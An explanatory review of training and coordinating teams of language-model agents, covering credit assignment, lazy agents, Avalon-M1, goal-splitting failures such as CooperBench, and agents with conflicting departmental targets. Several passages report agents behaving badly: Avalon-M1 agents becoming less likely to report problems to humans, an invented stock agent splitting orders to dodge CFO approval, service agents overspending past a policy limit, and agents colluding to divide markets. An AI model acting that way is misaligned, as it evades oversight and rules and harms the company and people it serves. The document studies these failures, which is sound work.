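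Another approach, *value factorisation*, breaks the team's predicted value into a value for each agent. VDN, also from 2018, adds the agents' values together. QMIX, from the same year, allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick the action with the highest value for itself. A sum cannot represent the three sites exactly, because what agent 2 adds by standing at A depends on whether agent 1 is there.

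Later studies made it less clear that methods built for credit assignment were necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which a standard learning algorithm, given only the team reward, matched these methods on the same StarCraft combat tasks.

Language models make it easier to measure credit directly, since a developer can often restart a conversation from any point in its written record. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) introduces a method that replays a team's work up to a particular decision, tries a different action there and lets the team continue. This would work less well if the team had already sent emails or placed orders, because restarting the conversation doesn't undo them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with its result without one agent, as a difference reward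 does. The method often improved the performance of pairs of agents on mathematical problems, but the gains varied across models and sets of problems.

Few methods score individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers and systems, of which 23 attach the training signal to whole agents and only two attach it to messages. The selection wasn't meant to be representative of the field.

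### Lazy agents

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found free-riding in a pair of language-model agents that shared one reward. They studied ReMA, a system in which two copies of a model take turns working on a maths problem. A planning agent breaks the problem down and gives instructions, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Only the final answer earns a reward, and ReMA credits every turn equally.

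Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's contribution by hiding one of its messages from the model and checking how much the model's predictions of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero as training went on. It often returned a blank or summarised what the planner had already written, and the planner did nearly all the work.

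The pair's accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of only three problems and so weak evidence of harm. The comparison with a single agent is more informative. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one agent trained alone averaged 55.1% over seven sets of problems, while the ReMA pair averaged 52.0%. The gap was smaller with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the single agent averaged 58.1% and the pair 57.2%.

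Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula. To stop long conversations from dominating, ReMA divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns, *T*. Suppose two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short conversation's turns three times as strongly if they are otherwise alike. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were consistently shorter, so the formula favoured them.

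This argument works for successes but not for failures. Zhang and colleagues write that the formula also penalises short failures less than long ones, but the same division makes the penalty on each turn of a two-turn failure three times as large. The bias towards laziness must therefore come from successful conversations.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by *T* and adds a reward for influence. The influence of a message is its measured effect on the next one, averaged over similar messages from other attempts so that the exact wording matters less. Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it if doing so made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The resulting pairs averaged 58.4% with the smaller model and 62.5% with the larger one, both ahead of the single agents.

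Zhang and colleagues then tested the remedy with one part left out at a time, using the smaller model and four of the seven problem sets. The averages below come from their individual scores.

| Training | Average over four sets of problems |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.2% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by *T* | 45.0% |
| Dr. MAMR without the reward for influence | 43.6% |
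| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2% |

The pair beat a single agent only when Zhang and colleagues both corrected the formula and rewarded individual influence. Some of these sets are small (one has 30 problems), so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a confident mistake can change what the next agent writes as much as a good idea can.

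### Avalon-M1: one reward for a whole organisation

A year later, Zarov and colleagues trained much larger teams without individual credit. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. One agent, the "CEO", reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, choosing their roles and tools. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in what they have read and been told to do. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

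The model first learned from 38,374 examples produced by another language model. Zarov and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research. For each attempt at a task, they added up all the reward the agents earned before a time limit. They compared the totals of 16 attempts at the same task to calculate each attempt's advantage, which they applied to every word its agents had written.

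The time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work. Without one, a team that finished in an hour would earn no more than a single agent that took five. Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks with partial scores, such as the proportion of tests a program passes, so that a team that got further before the deadline earned more. They raised the limit from two hours to just over five as training went on. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the amount of hiring is not evidence that the agents found it useful.

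After 200 training steps, the average score across single agents and teams of three sizes had risen from 46.3% to 51.8% on 16 benchmarks. The trained model scored higher with a budget of eight specialists than alone on 12 of the benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Two other models did worse as teams than alone in the same software. Nemotron 3 Super, which another company had trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points on average, and Inkling Small lost 5.2. Putting several agents together was therefore not enough to produce a gain, although Zarov and colleagues note that those two models may just have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

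A team of nine also produces many more tokens than one agent. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team. They also ran eight agents that could not communicate and had the same model choose the best of the eight answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | One agent | CEO with up to eight specialists | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Best of eight separate agents |
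|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO (in-depth research) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

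On the benchmarks where the team beat one ordinary agent, the agent with extra tokens achieved about four-fifths of the team's combined gain. Over the 14 benchmarks with all the comparisons, the team was less than a point ahead of the eight separate agents. Most of the team's advantage in accuracy therefore came from using more tokens. Its advantage in speed was larger. Zarov and colleagues estimate that, leaving out delays from busy servers, the team took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens and a little over half as long as the separate agents.

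Even these comparisons may overstate the team's advantage. About 90% of the tokens in training came from team attempts, and Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. Jha and colleagues make this objection to Avalon-M1. In their maze task, they trained single agents on a matching budget, and six communicating agents succeeded about seven percentage points more often than the best of six single agents.

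### The organisation the agents learned

The software fixed only the CEO's position, and the rest of the structure changed during training. Early on, every specialist usually reported to the CEO. Later, CEOs on software projects began to hire a lead engineer, a role that grew from about 1% to 11% of hires. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the CEO read it 25 times as often as another specialist's.

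The lead did about twice as much of the building as any other specialist and used only 6.5% of its actions for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues liken this to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others assist. The opening plans also shifted toward this arrangement. The proportion that divided a program into components for different agents to build fell from 71% to 36%, while the proportion in which one agent built and others tested or reviewed rose from 22% to 49%.

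On other kinds of task too, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of hires with reviewing roles doubled to 26%. The developers had not specified any of these roles in the reward. The roles emerged either because they raised teams' scores or because they accompanied something else that did. No experiment tested whether the lead engineers or the reviews themselves improved the results. In two of three safety tests, the agents also became much less likely to report a problem to a human.

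Larger teams spent more of their time on coordination, from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. They also did not always perform better: on the olympiad proofs, teams with a budget of four specialists scored 45.2%, while those with a budget of eight scored 39.0%.

### Why one team became lazy and another did not

The findings on ReMA and Avalon-M1 conflict less than they seem to. ReMA's planner ran on the same model as the reasoning agent and could solve many of the problems without help. When the reasoning agent stopped contributing, the team's score hardly changed, so that agent's difference reward was probably close to zero. A team reward cannot discourage idleness that does not lower the team's score. In Jha and colleagues' number task, by contrast, a single silent agent made the whole team fail, and the agents learned to share under the team reward. Avalon-M1's deadline had a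 similar though weaker effect, because an idle specialist used up time in which the team could have earned more.

Avalon-M1 also had more data to average out the noise. Zarov and colleagues based each update on at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, and up to 900 groups later in training. They still describe the noise as a serious difficulty for long tasks with many agents, and are unsure whether the method would work for teams of hundreds.

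The success of Avalon-M1 does not prove that all its agents did their share of the work, since Zarov and colleagues did not estimate what each one contributed. The agents seem to have become more helpful, as the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But some may still have been free-riding. According to a curve that Zarov and colleagues fitted to their data, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. However, many of those projects had a fixed specification and may not have needed more code. On open-ended projects, the figure was about 3.9.

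*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trained a lead agent and its subagents to answer difficult research questions, starting with a model that got 72.50% of BrowseComp right. Further training with the same team advantage for every agent lowered this score to 71.00%. Training only the lead agent instead, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5, lowered it to 70.39%.

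Wu and colleagues then had a separate model judge whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. A harmful report got no credit if the team succeeded, and a helpful report got no blame if the team failed. Neutral reports received the team's advantage as before. Accuracy rose to 73.49%. The judge labelled 31.5% of reports helpful, up from 21.2% under the plain team reward, and 9.9% harmful, down from 13.8%. These labels are weaker evidence than the accuracy because the training used the same kind of judgement.

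The final gain over the starting model was only one percentage point. Wu and colleagues compared just four attempts at each question, so a plain team reward might have done better with as much data as Avalon-M1 had. Even so, their method avoids the problem in the Overcooked kitchen, because agents earn rewards only through the team's answer and the judge only blocks misdirected credit or blame. To do this, the judge needs the correct answer, which a developer has for a quiz but not for most of the work that would justify using eight specialists.

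## When a goal is split into sub-goals

In Wu and colleagues' team of research agents, the lead agent had the whole question and each subagent had only the part it had to look up. Many multi-agent systems work this way to save space in each agent's context window. Unlike an agent whose reward favours its own part at the expense of the whole, such a subagent may be competent and willing to help, but it can still make a choice that harms the joint result.

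### When the parts can be handled separately

Suppose one agent chooses *x*, another chooses *y*, and the team wants the lowest total cost. The goal splits cleanly if

total cost = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

The first agent can then minimise *f* while the second minimises *g*, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. This may no longer work if they must also minimise a term *h*(*x*, *y*) that depends on both choices.

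Two agents are planning a trip to a city that has an airport and a hotel in the north and another of each in the south. One agent books the flight and the other books the hotel. If the airport and hotel they choose are on opposite sides of the city, the traveller pays 60 to cross town.

| Airport | Hotel | Flight | Room | Crossing town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 80 | 150 | 0 | 230 |
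| North | South | 80 | 110 | 60 | 250 |
| South | North | 100 | 150 | 60 | 310 |
| South | South | 100 | 110 | 0 | 210 |

The flight agent picks the north airport because it is 20 cheaper, and the hotel agent picks the south hotel because it is 40 cheaper. Both agents follow their instructions, but neither set of instructions includes the cost of crossing town, so together they spend 250 when the best plan costs 210.

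A joint term doesn't always do harm. If crossing town cost 20 or less, no plan would beat the one the agents chose separately. More generally, let *x*₁ and *y*₁ be the separate choices and *x*₂ and *y*₂ the best joint plan. Each agent has already done as well as possible on its own part, so *f*(*x*₁) ≤ *f*(*x*₂) and *g*(*y*₁) ≤ *g*(*y*₂), and therefore

loss from splitting ≤ *h*(*x*₁, *y*₁) − *h*(*x*₂, *y*₂)

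For the trip this limit is 60, and the actual loss is 40 because the flight agent did save 20 on the ticket.

A designer can keep the loss small by dividing the work where the parts depend little on each other. *Claim Plane* (2026), a proposal for coordinating coding agents, describes Co-Coder, a system that applies this idea to software. Co-Coder treats a program as a network of parts linked by dependencies and looks for a division that lets agents work in parallel without too much communication.

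Passing information in one direction helps, but the result can depend on which agent goes first. If the flight agent books a flight to the north airport and tells the hotel agent, the hotel agent will choose the north hotel, for a total of 230. If the hotel agent goes first, it books the south hotel, the flight agent chooses the south airport, and they find the best plan. To be sure of finding the best plan in every case, someone has to compare the combinations of flights and hotels.

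That comparison can be difficult even for one agent that sees everything. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, asks for itineraries that meet many requirements at once, such as a budget for the whole trip. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. It failed partly because it lost track of the overall task while pursuing a sub-goal. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best configuration with outside programs to check the plans reached about 65%. The gap between meeting each requirement and meeting all of them matters more than the percentages, since these are old models.

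### What gets lost in the split

The cost of crossing town is an example of a requirement that no sub-goal includes. In software, speed and security are often like this because they depend on every part of the program.

A split can also assign tasks that depend on each other to different agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of hiring a new employee, where the human resources agent processes the hire, the IT agent sets up access and the finance agent sets up payroll. If the start date changes and only the IT agent is told, the employee may have a working laptop but not get paid.

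Some dependencies come from the agents' shared environment, not the work itself. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that were rebuilding different features of a program. Each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, /tmp/t1, for its own test files. The second agent replaced the first one's files, and the first kept testing with the wrong ones. Nothing in the plan connected the two tasks, so a designer who checked only the plan would have thought they were independent.

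Agents may also fill a gap in their instructions with conflicting assumptions. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes two agents that write parts of the same program. One stores its records as a list, while the other expects a dictionary, where each record is looked up by its ID. Either format would work if both agents used it.

Context can also be lost in the handoff. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a supervisor told a worker to log in to a phone service with an email address. The worker read in the documentation that a phone number was required but did not tell the supervisor, and the login failed. The supervisor never asked what was wrong. Such a gap can grow as work passes between agents, and how much it grows depends on how the agents are connected.

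### Fourteen types of failure

To find out how multi-agent teams fail in practice, Cemri and colleagues collected records of seven frameworks at work, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Expert annotators read 150 records and built a list of failure types from what they saw. They refined the definitions until they agreed closely when labelling separately (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A language model then used the list to label 1,642 records from teams running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

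The shares below are percentages of all recorded failures. The last column, inferred from the definitions, shows whether a failure requires divided work, could result from it, or has no particular connection with it.

| Category | Failure | Share | Result of the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Possibly |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Yes |
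| | Repeating steps | 15.7% | No |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | No |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | No |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | No |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Possibly |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Possibly |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | Yes |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
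| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Possibly |
| | Checking nothing, or not enough | 8.2% | Possibly |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Possibly |

Only about 4% of the failures require more than one agent. About 46% have no particular connection with divided work. These include the largest item under misalignment between agents, a mismatch between reasoning and action, which can also occur in an agent working alone. The remaining half may or may not result from dividing the work. For example, an agent may disobey the task specification because it saw only part of it or because it read all of it carelessly. The classification is therefore a good guide to what goes wrong in teams, but it doesn't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

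The exact shares also changed between revisions of the paper. For this reason, *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at each handoff, leaves out the shares of individual types.

Later studies have found several of the types again. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches cases from teams of forecasting agents to two of the three categories. In one case, the later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another, an agent gave up a correct minority view because its peers criticized it. These individual cases confirm that the types recur, but not how often.

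The mix of failures seems to depend on what the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private information, whereas most of the evidence behind the original list came from teams with a common workspace. The paper's new list has no equivalent of repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations. Agents still ignored each other's input, in a form the paper calls "delegation without integration". Failing to ask for clarification and disobeying or distorting the task became more severe problems. Some failures were new, such as never discovering that another agent had a useful ability.

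### CooperBench: two features in one program

A direct test of splitting a goal has to compare a team with one agent that does the same work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes 652 tasks for this comparison, built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of adding two features to the same program. The researchers confirmed that the two features were compatible by writing code that implemented both, but the separate reference solutions for each feature conflicted in 77% of tasks.

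In the team version, each agent sees the description of only one feature. It works on its own copy of the program, can message its partner at any time, and may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of changes, with help from a small model that resolves trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
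|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558. In a revised version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked only at pairs of features that the agents could each build alone. The best models still failed about half the time when they worked together, so weak coding can't explain the difference. The split was manageable for pairs of human developers, who solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten.

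*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If a broken task fails under both arrangements, it lowers both columns of the table but leaves their ratio unchanged. The gap also persisted with a newer model. On a subset of 47 tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and a pair solved 13.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. But if the features had succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so agents in larger teams probably also interfered with each other more.

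Messages solved only part of the problem. They raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% when the agents' work had to combine through an ordinary merge. Once software had resolved the simpler conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents used messages to agree on where each would edit, which the software could largely handle without them, and paid less attention to what the code should do.

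One pair of agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The function is part of Jinja, a library for generating text. The first agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One of the new options should have been off by default, but the second agent described it as on in a status message, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

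Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand to find the causes. In 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and its partner had no way to check. The most common problem, at 42%, was that an agent heard its partner's plan and then worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In Cemri and colleagues' data, ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of failures. The two lists define their types differently, but the contrast makes sense because an agent working on a separate copy can't see its partner's changes, so it has to remember them and work out their effects.

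The problem also occurs outside programming. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on mazes, alone and in pairs with incomplete information. Models that could solve a maze alone often did worse when they had to collaborate.

### Interface contracts

One remedy is to agree, before anyone starts, on what the parts must have in common. An *interface contract* lists what one part provides to the others, such as the names of its functions, the inputs they accept and the results they return. For the Jinja function, one line stating the default would have exposed the disagreement.

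*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* shows what can happen when agents don't have a complete description of the functions they must all use. A coding system assigned some agents to rebuild a library and others to test it. The first test of the assembled program produced nine failures, which the main agent then had to sort out.

Chacón Sartori measured how much it helps to describe the work in more detail. In 51 tasks, two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half the functions of one component, without seeing the code that set up its shared data. To make a clash likely, their prompts told one to use lists and the other to use dictionaries. Their combined code passed 24.6% of tests when they were given only the functions' names and inputs, and 58.2% when they were given full descriptions and examples.

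This is a large improvement, but a single agent improved just as much, from 55.8% to 88.6%. The gap between the single agent and the agents that split the work stayed at around 30 percentage points regardless of how detailed the description was. The gap is probably larger than in ordinary work, because few designers give their agents opposite instructions and because the single agent could also see how the program stored its data.

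A contract also has to stay accurate as the work goes on. *AECP* (2026) warns that agents can agree on an interface and then write code that departs from it. In its design, one agent declares an interface and the others immediately build against a placeholder version. Software later checks that the finished code matches the declaration. If the interface changes, the agents that depend on it must look at the new version before they can finish.

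Some evidence suggests that this kind of enforcement is worthwhile. In Du and colleagues' system, Relic, agents propose rules, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to an interface, and software enforces the ones the team adopts. When new agents took over without inheriting any rules, their programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests. This rose to 34.6% when they inherited the rules as text, and to 41.2% when software also enforced them. More than half of the gain came from the written rules alone.

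### Shared context

Another remedy is to show the agents more of the overall task, such as the original request, each other's sub-goals or shared notes. Chacón Sartori estimated how much this could help by varying whether the agents saw the code that set up the shared data. Hidden information accounted for about 11 percentage points of the gap between two agents and one. Another 16 points came from the difficulty of writing compatible code separately, which remained even when nothing was hidden.

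Shared context also takes up the space that splitting the work was meant to save, so the timing and content of messages matter more than their number. When CooperBench agents sent a plan in their first turn, 29.4% of attempts ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when they did not. Successful agents also mentioned more specific files and line numbers. Agents that plan early may be better at the task, so these comparisons don't prove that forcing every agent to plan would help. Changing the prompt helped only marginally, and the researchers told Stanford HAI (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, that developers will have to train agents to cooperate.

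### Integration tests

An integration test runs the parts together, so it can find problems that no test of a single part will reveal. For example, one agent may rename a data field while another writes code that uses the old name. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such changes can merge without conflict, and that each agent's work looks correct when checked on its own.

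The best evidence that checking the whole program improves results comes from ChatDev. Its reviewers approved a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess, because they had checked only that the code was sound. When Cemri and colleagues added a step in which the agents checked the program against the user's overall aim, the success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. Clearer role descriptions raised it by 9.4 points.

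Testing only at the end leaves little time for repairs, and it can't catch a failure to meet a requirement that nobody wrote a test for. In the travel example, a test that only confirmed both bookings would pass the plan costing 250. To find the fault, the test would have to compare the plan's total cost with those of other plans.

### An owner for the whole

One agent can also take responsibility for the joint result. Chacón Sartori gave the two agents' incompatible code to a third agent to merge. When the third agent had the full specification, its merged code passed 88.9% of tests, the same as a single agent's code. Giving it a list of the conflicts between the two halves did not improve the result, and slightly lowered the score when it had the specification.

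The experiment shows that an owner needs to know the goal and not just the points of disagreement. It doesn't show that the two original agents contributed anything useful to the apparent repair, because an agent with the full specification could have written the whole component itself.

CooperBench's project page describes a later version of the benchmark in which a lead agent adds tasks to a shared list and the other agents claim them. All the agents can keep notes in a common folder. In results that Du and colleagues compiled for the 469 working tasks, a team of this kind solved 74.4%, compared with 59.1% for equal partners that could exchange code. Relic solved 79.1%. These systems may have differed in other ways, including the model they ran on, so the team's higher score than the equal partners can't be attributed entirely to having a leader. On the 47 tasks where the model was the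 same, Relic's pairs solved 28 and the single agent solved 26, a difference too small to show that the pairs were better.

An owner doesn't have to redo all the work if it knows which costs and requirements involve more than one part. For the trip, the agents could search hundreds of flights and rooms and report only the cheapest flight and the cheapest room on each side of town. The owner would need only those four prices and the cost of crossing town to find the plan for 210.

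## When each agent has an objective of its own

The flight and hotel agents had no reason to hide a price from whoever combined their results, because neither gained when the trip cost more. Agents with their own targets may have such a reason. Companies often judge sales by revenue, purchasing by savings and customer support by how quickly it closes complaints. If each department gives its agent the department's target, the company's agents can gain at each other's expense.

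Game theorists call such a group *mixed-motive*, because each agent weighs its own interest against the group's. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes most realistic groups of agents as mixed-motive. Agents with a common owner can still have mixed motives. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues discusses mixed motives among organisations that deploy agents under agreed rules, and it counts a division or even a single team as an organisation. Two departments may therefore need the same sort of agreement as two firms, although their common owner can also change their targets.

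### Two agents that escalate

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report includes an invented example of such a conflict. The stock agent that splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 aims to have products available when customers order them, while the cash-flow agent aims to keep down the money tied up in unsold goods.

A product occasionally sells out, so the stock agent begins to keep three months' supply. The cash-flow agent sees money sitting in slow-moving goods and delays the purchase orders, and the stock agent responds by marking every order "critical". The cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for large orders, which the stock agent avoids by splitting them. The company now loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some products and has too many of others.

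More information would have helped the flight and hotel agents, but it would not end this conflict. Even if the stock agent were given the cost of the lost discounts, its own score would still improve with every order it got through.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether real agents behave like this by simulating several months of purchasing and recording each agent's target alongside the company's profit. A language model could label each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get around a rule. If split orders become more common while both agents keep meeting their targets, the targets don't reflect the harm to the company.

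### A shared resource

A simple model shows how much a company can lose. Suppose *n* agents from different departments share a computer cluster that becomes slower as they use it more. Agent *i* chooses its use *xᵢ*, and *X* is the total use. Each unit of use is worth 12 − *X*, so agent *i* earns

*xᵢ* × (12 − *X*)

The company earns *X* × (12 − *X*) in total. This is highest when *X* is 6, which gives 36.

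If two agents use 3 units each, they earn 18 each. If one raises its use to 4.5 units, the value of each unit falls from 6 to 4.5, and that agent earns 20.25. The other agent's earnings fall to 13.5, and the company's total falls from 36 to 33.75. The other agent can now gain by using more as well.

An agent does best by using (12 − *Y*)/2 units when the others use a total of *Y*. With two agents, both do this when each uses 4 units, and the company then earns 32. These choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

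With *n* agents, each uses 12/(*n* + 1) at the equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* measures the damage by dividing the best possible total by the total at the worst equilibrium. This game has only one equilibrium, so its price of anarchy is (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*).

| Agents | Use by each agent | Total use | Total payoff | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1.125 |
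| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 3.03 |

Each extra unit lowers the value of all the units already in use. An agent counts this loss only on its own units, which are half of the total with two agents but a tenth with ten. Separate objectives that cause a company small losses in a trial with few agents can therefore cause large losses when it adds more.

### When local objectives agree with the whole

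The cluster is an example of a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function *P* tracks every agent's incentives: whenever one agent changes its choice, *P* changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. For two agents sharing the cluster,

*P* = 12(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁² − *x*₂² − *x*₁*x*₂

When one agent moved from 3 units to 4.5, its payoff rose by 2.25. *P* also rose by 2.25, from 45 to 47.25. If the agents take turns making their best choice, *P* rises toward its maximum of 48, where each agent uses 4 units, so they settle there instead of escalating forever. But the choices that maximize *P* don't maximize the company's total, so a potential game can be stable and still waste a good part of the resource.

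Local objectives are aligned with the whole if any change an agent makes alone raises its own score exactly when it raises the company's total. Difference rewards have this property by design, and so do goals that split cleanly, since no agent's choice affects another's part. The cluster does not have it, because as two agents go from 3 units each to 4, each can raise its own score by using a little more, but doing so lowers the company's total.

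Giving the agents the same objective removes the conflict between them, but they still have to agree on how much each will use. If the company credited each agent with its total earnings, any split of 6 units between them would give the best result. But if each agent used all 6, they would use 12 in total and earn nothing.

Economists use the same formula to model competing firms in a Cournot market, where *xᵢ* is the amount a firm sells and 12 − *X* is the price. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents with competing profit goals colluded without an explicit agreement and divided markets between them. Sellers that hold back supply harm their customers, but a company that owned all the agents on the cluster would want them to show the same restraint. Such experiments often involve only two agents and a fixed way of interacting,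 so they provide little evidence about whether ten departmental agents would restrain themselves.

### Targets that stand in for the real aim

Each agent in the cluster model maximises the value of its own computing, which is something the company wants. Many real targets only approximate what the company wants. Suppose each department judged its agent by how many units it used. The two agents would then have no reason to stop at 4 units each. Even at 6 each, where a unit is worth nothing, both could improve their scores by using more. The conflict between the agents alone reduced the company's total from 36 to 32, and adding the poor target would reduce it to zero.

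In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that agents may pursue such a metric ruthlessly without improving the actual outcome, because they can't see how their task fits the company's strategy. An agent given the whole goal could also have a poor metric. But when each department has its own metric, an agent can improve its figures by moving a cost to another department, and no single set of figures shows the loss.

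### Service agents that overspent together

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested agents with separate targets in a simulated company. A customer opened five complaints over twelve days, and each went to a different agent: support, retention, billing, service recovery or escalation. The agents' targets included customer satisfaction, keeping the customer and closing the case on time. Each agent could pay the customer up to $20 without approval, but only once. Company policy limited the total to $40 per customer per quarter.

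The targets encouraged generous payments. Paying at least $10 to $15, depending on the complaint, raised the satisfaction score by two points, up to a maximum score of five. Paying nothing lowered it by one. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and most deadlines gave the agents only six to ten minutes. The $40 limit appeared in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. Another language model played the customer, who asked for money without mentioning earlier payments.

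Ma and colleagues ran the simulation 60 times with ten models. In 47 runs, the agents together paid more than $40 although every payment was within the $20 limit. Five models did this in all six of their runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did it in two.

Not knowing about earlier payments explains only part of this. In 69% of the runs that went over the limit, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier total in its context. In one run, the billing agent saw that the customer had received $40 and paid another $10, and the service recovery agent then saw the $50 total and paid another $15. Not knowing the rule may matter more, since the agent that crossed the limit had searched the policy in only 12.5% of these runs.

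The experiment had no version in which all the agents shared one goal, so it can't show how much of the overspending came from separate targets. The closest comparison is between two levels of pressure to meet those targets. Stronger pressure, which included warnings from a manager, raised the average total from $62.83 to $71.96 and the number of runs with this kind of overspending from 21 of 30 to 26 of 30. The agents already had separate targets under mild pressure, so the difference probably understates the targets' effect. The hidden rule and the secretive customer also made the test harder than many real workplaces would be.

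### The case for separate objectives

Despite these problems, a company may have good reasons to give agents their own objectives. A departmental target makes clear who is responsible for what. An agent that pursues only its own target needs fewer messages from the others. Separate objectives also let one role check another, as when an author's objective is to finish a report and a reviewer's is to keep mistakes out of it.

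The argument from responsibility works best when each target captures most of an agent's effect on the company. It fails for the retailer, where both agents meet their targets and nobody answers for the lost profit. Targets can also lead a manager to blame the wrong agent. In one of the customer-service runs, an escalation agent handed a case to billing but went on to write the final reply and close it. The system recorded both the missed target and the manager's warning under billing. Even correct records are of limited use because, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report, agents are not accountable for their actions as employees are. A manager can use a target to find which agent to fix, but still has to answer for the result.

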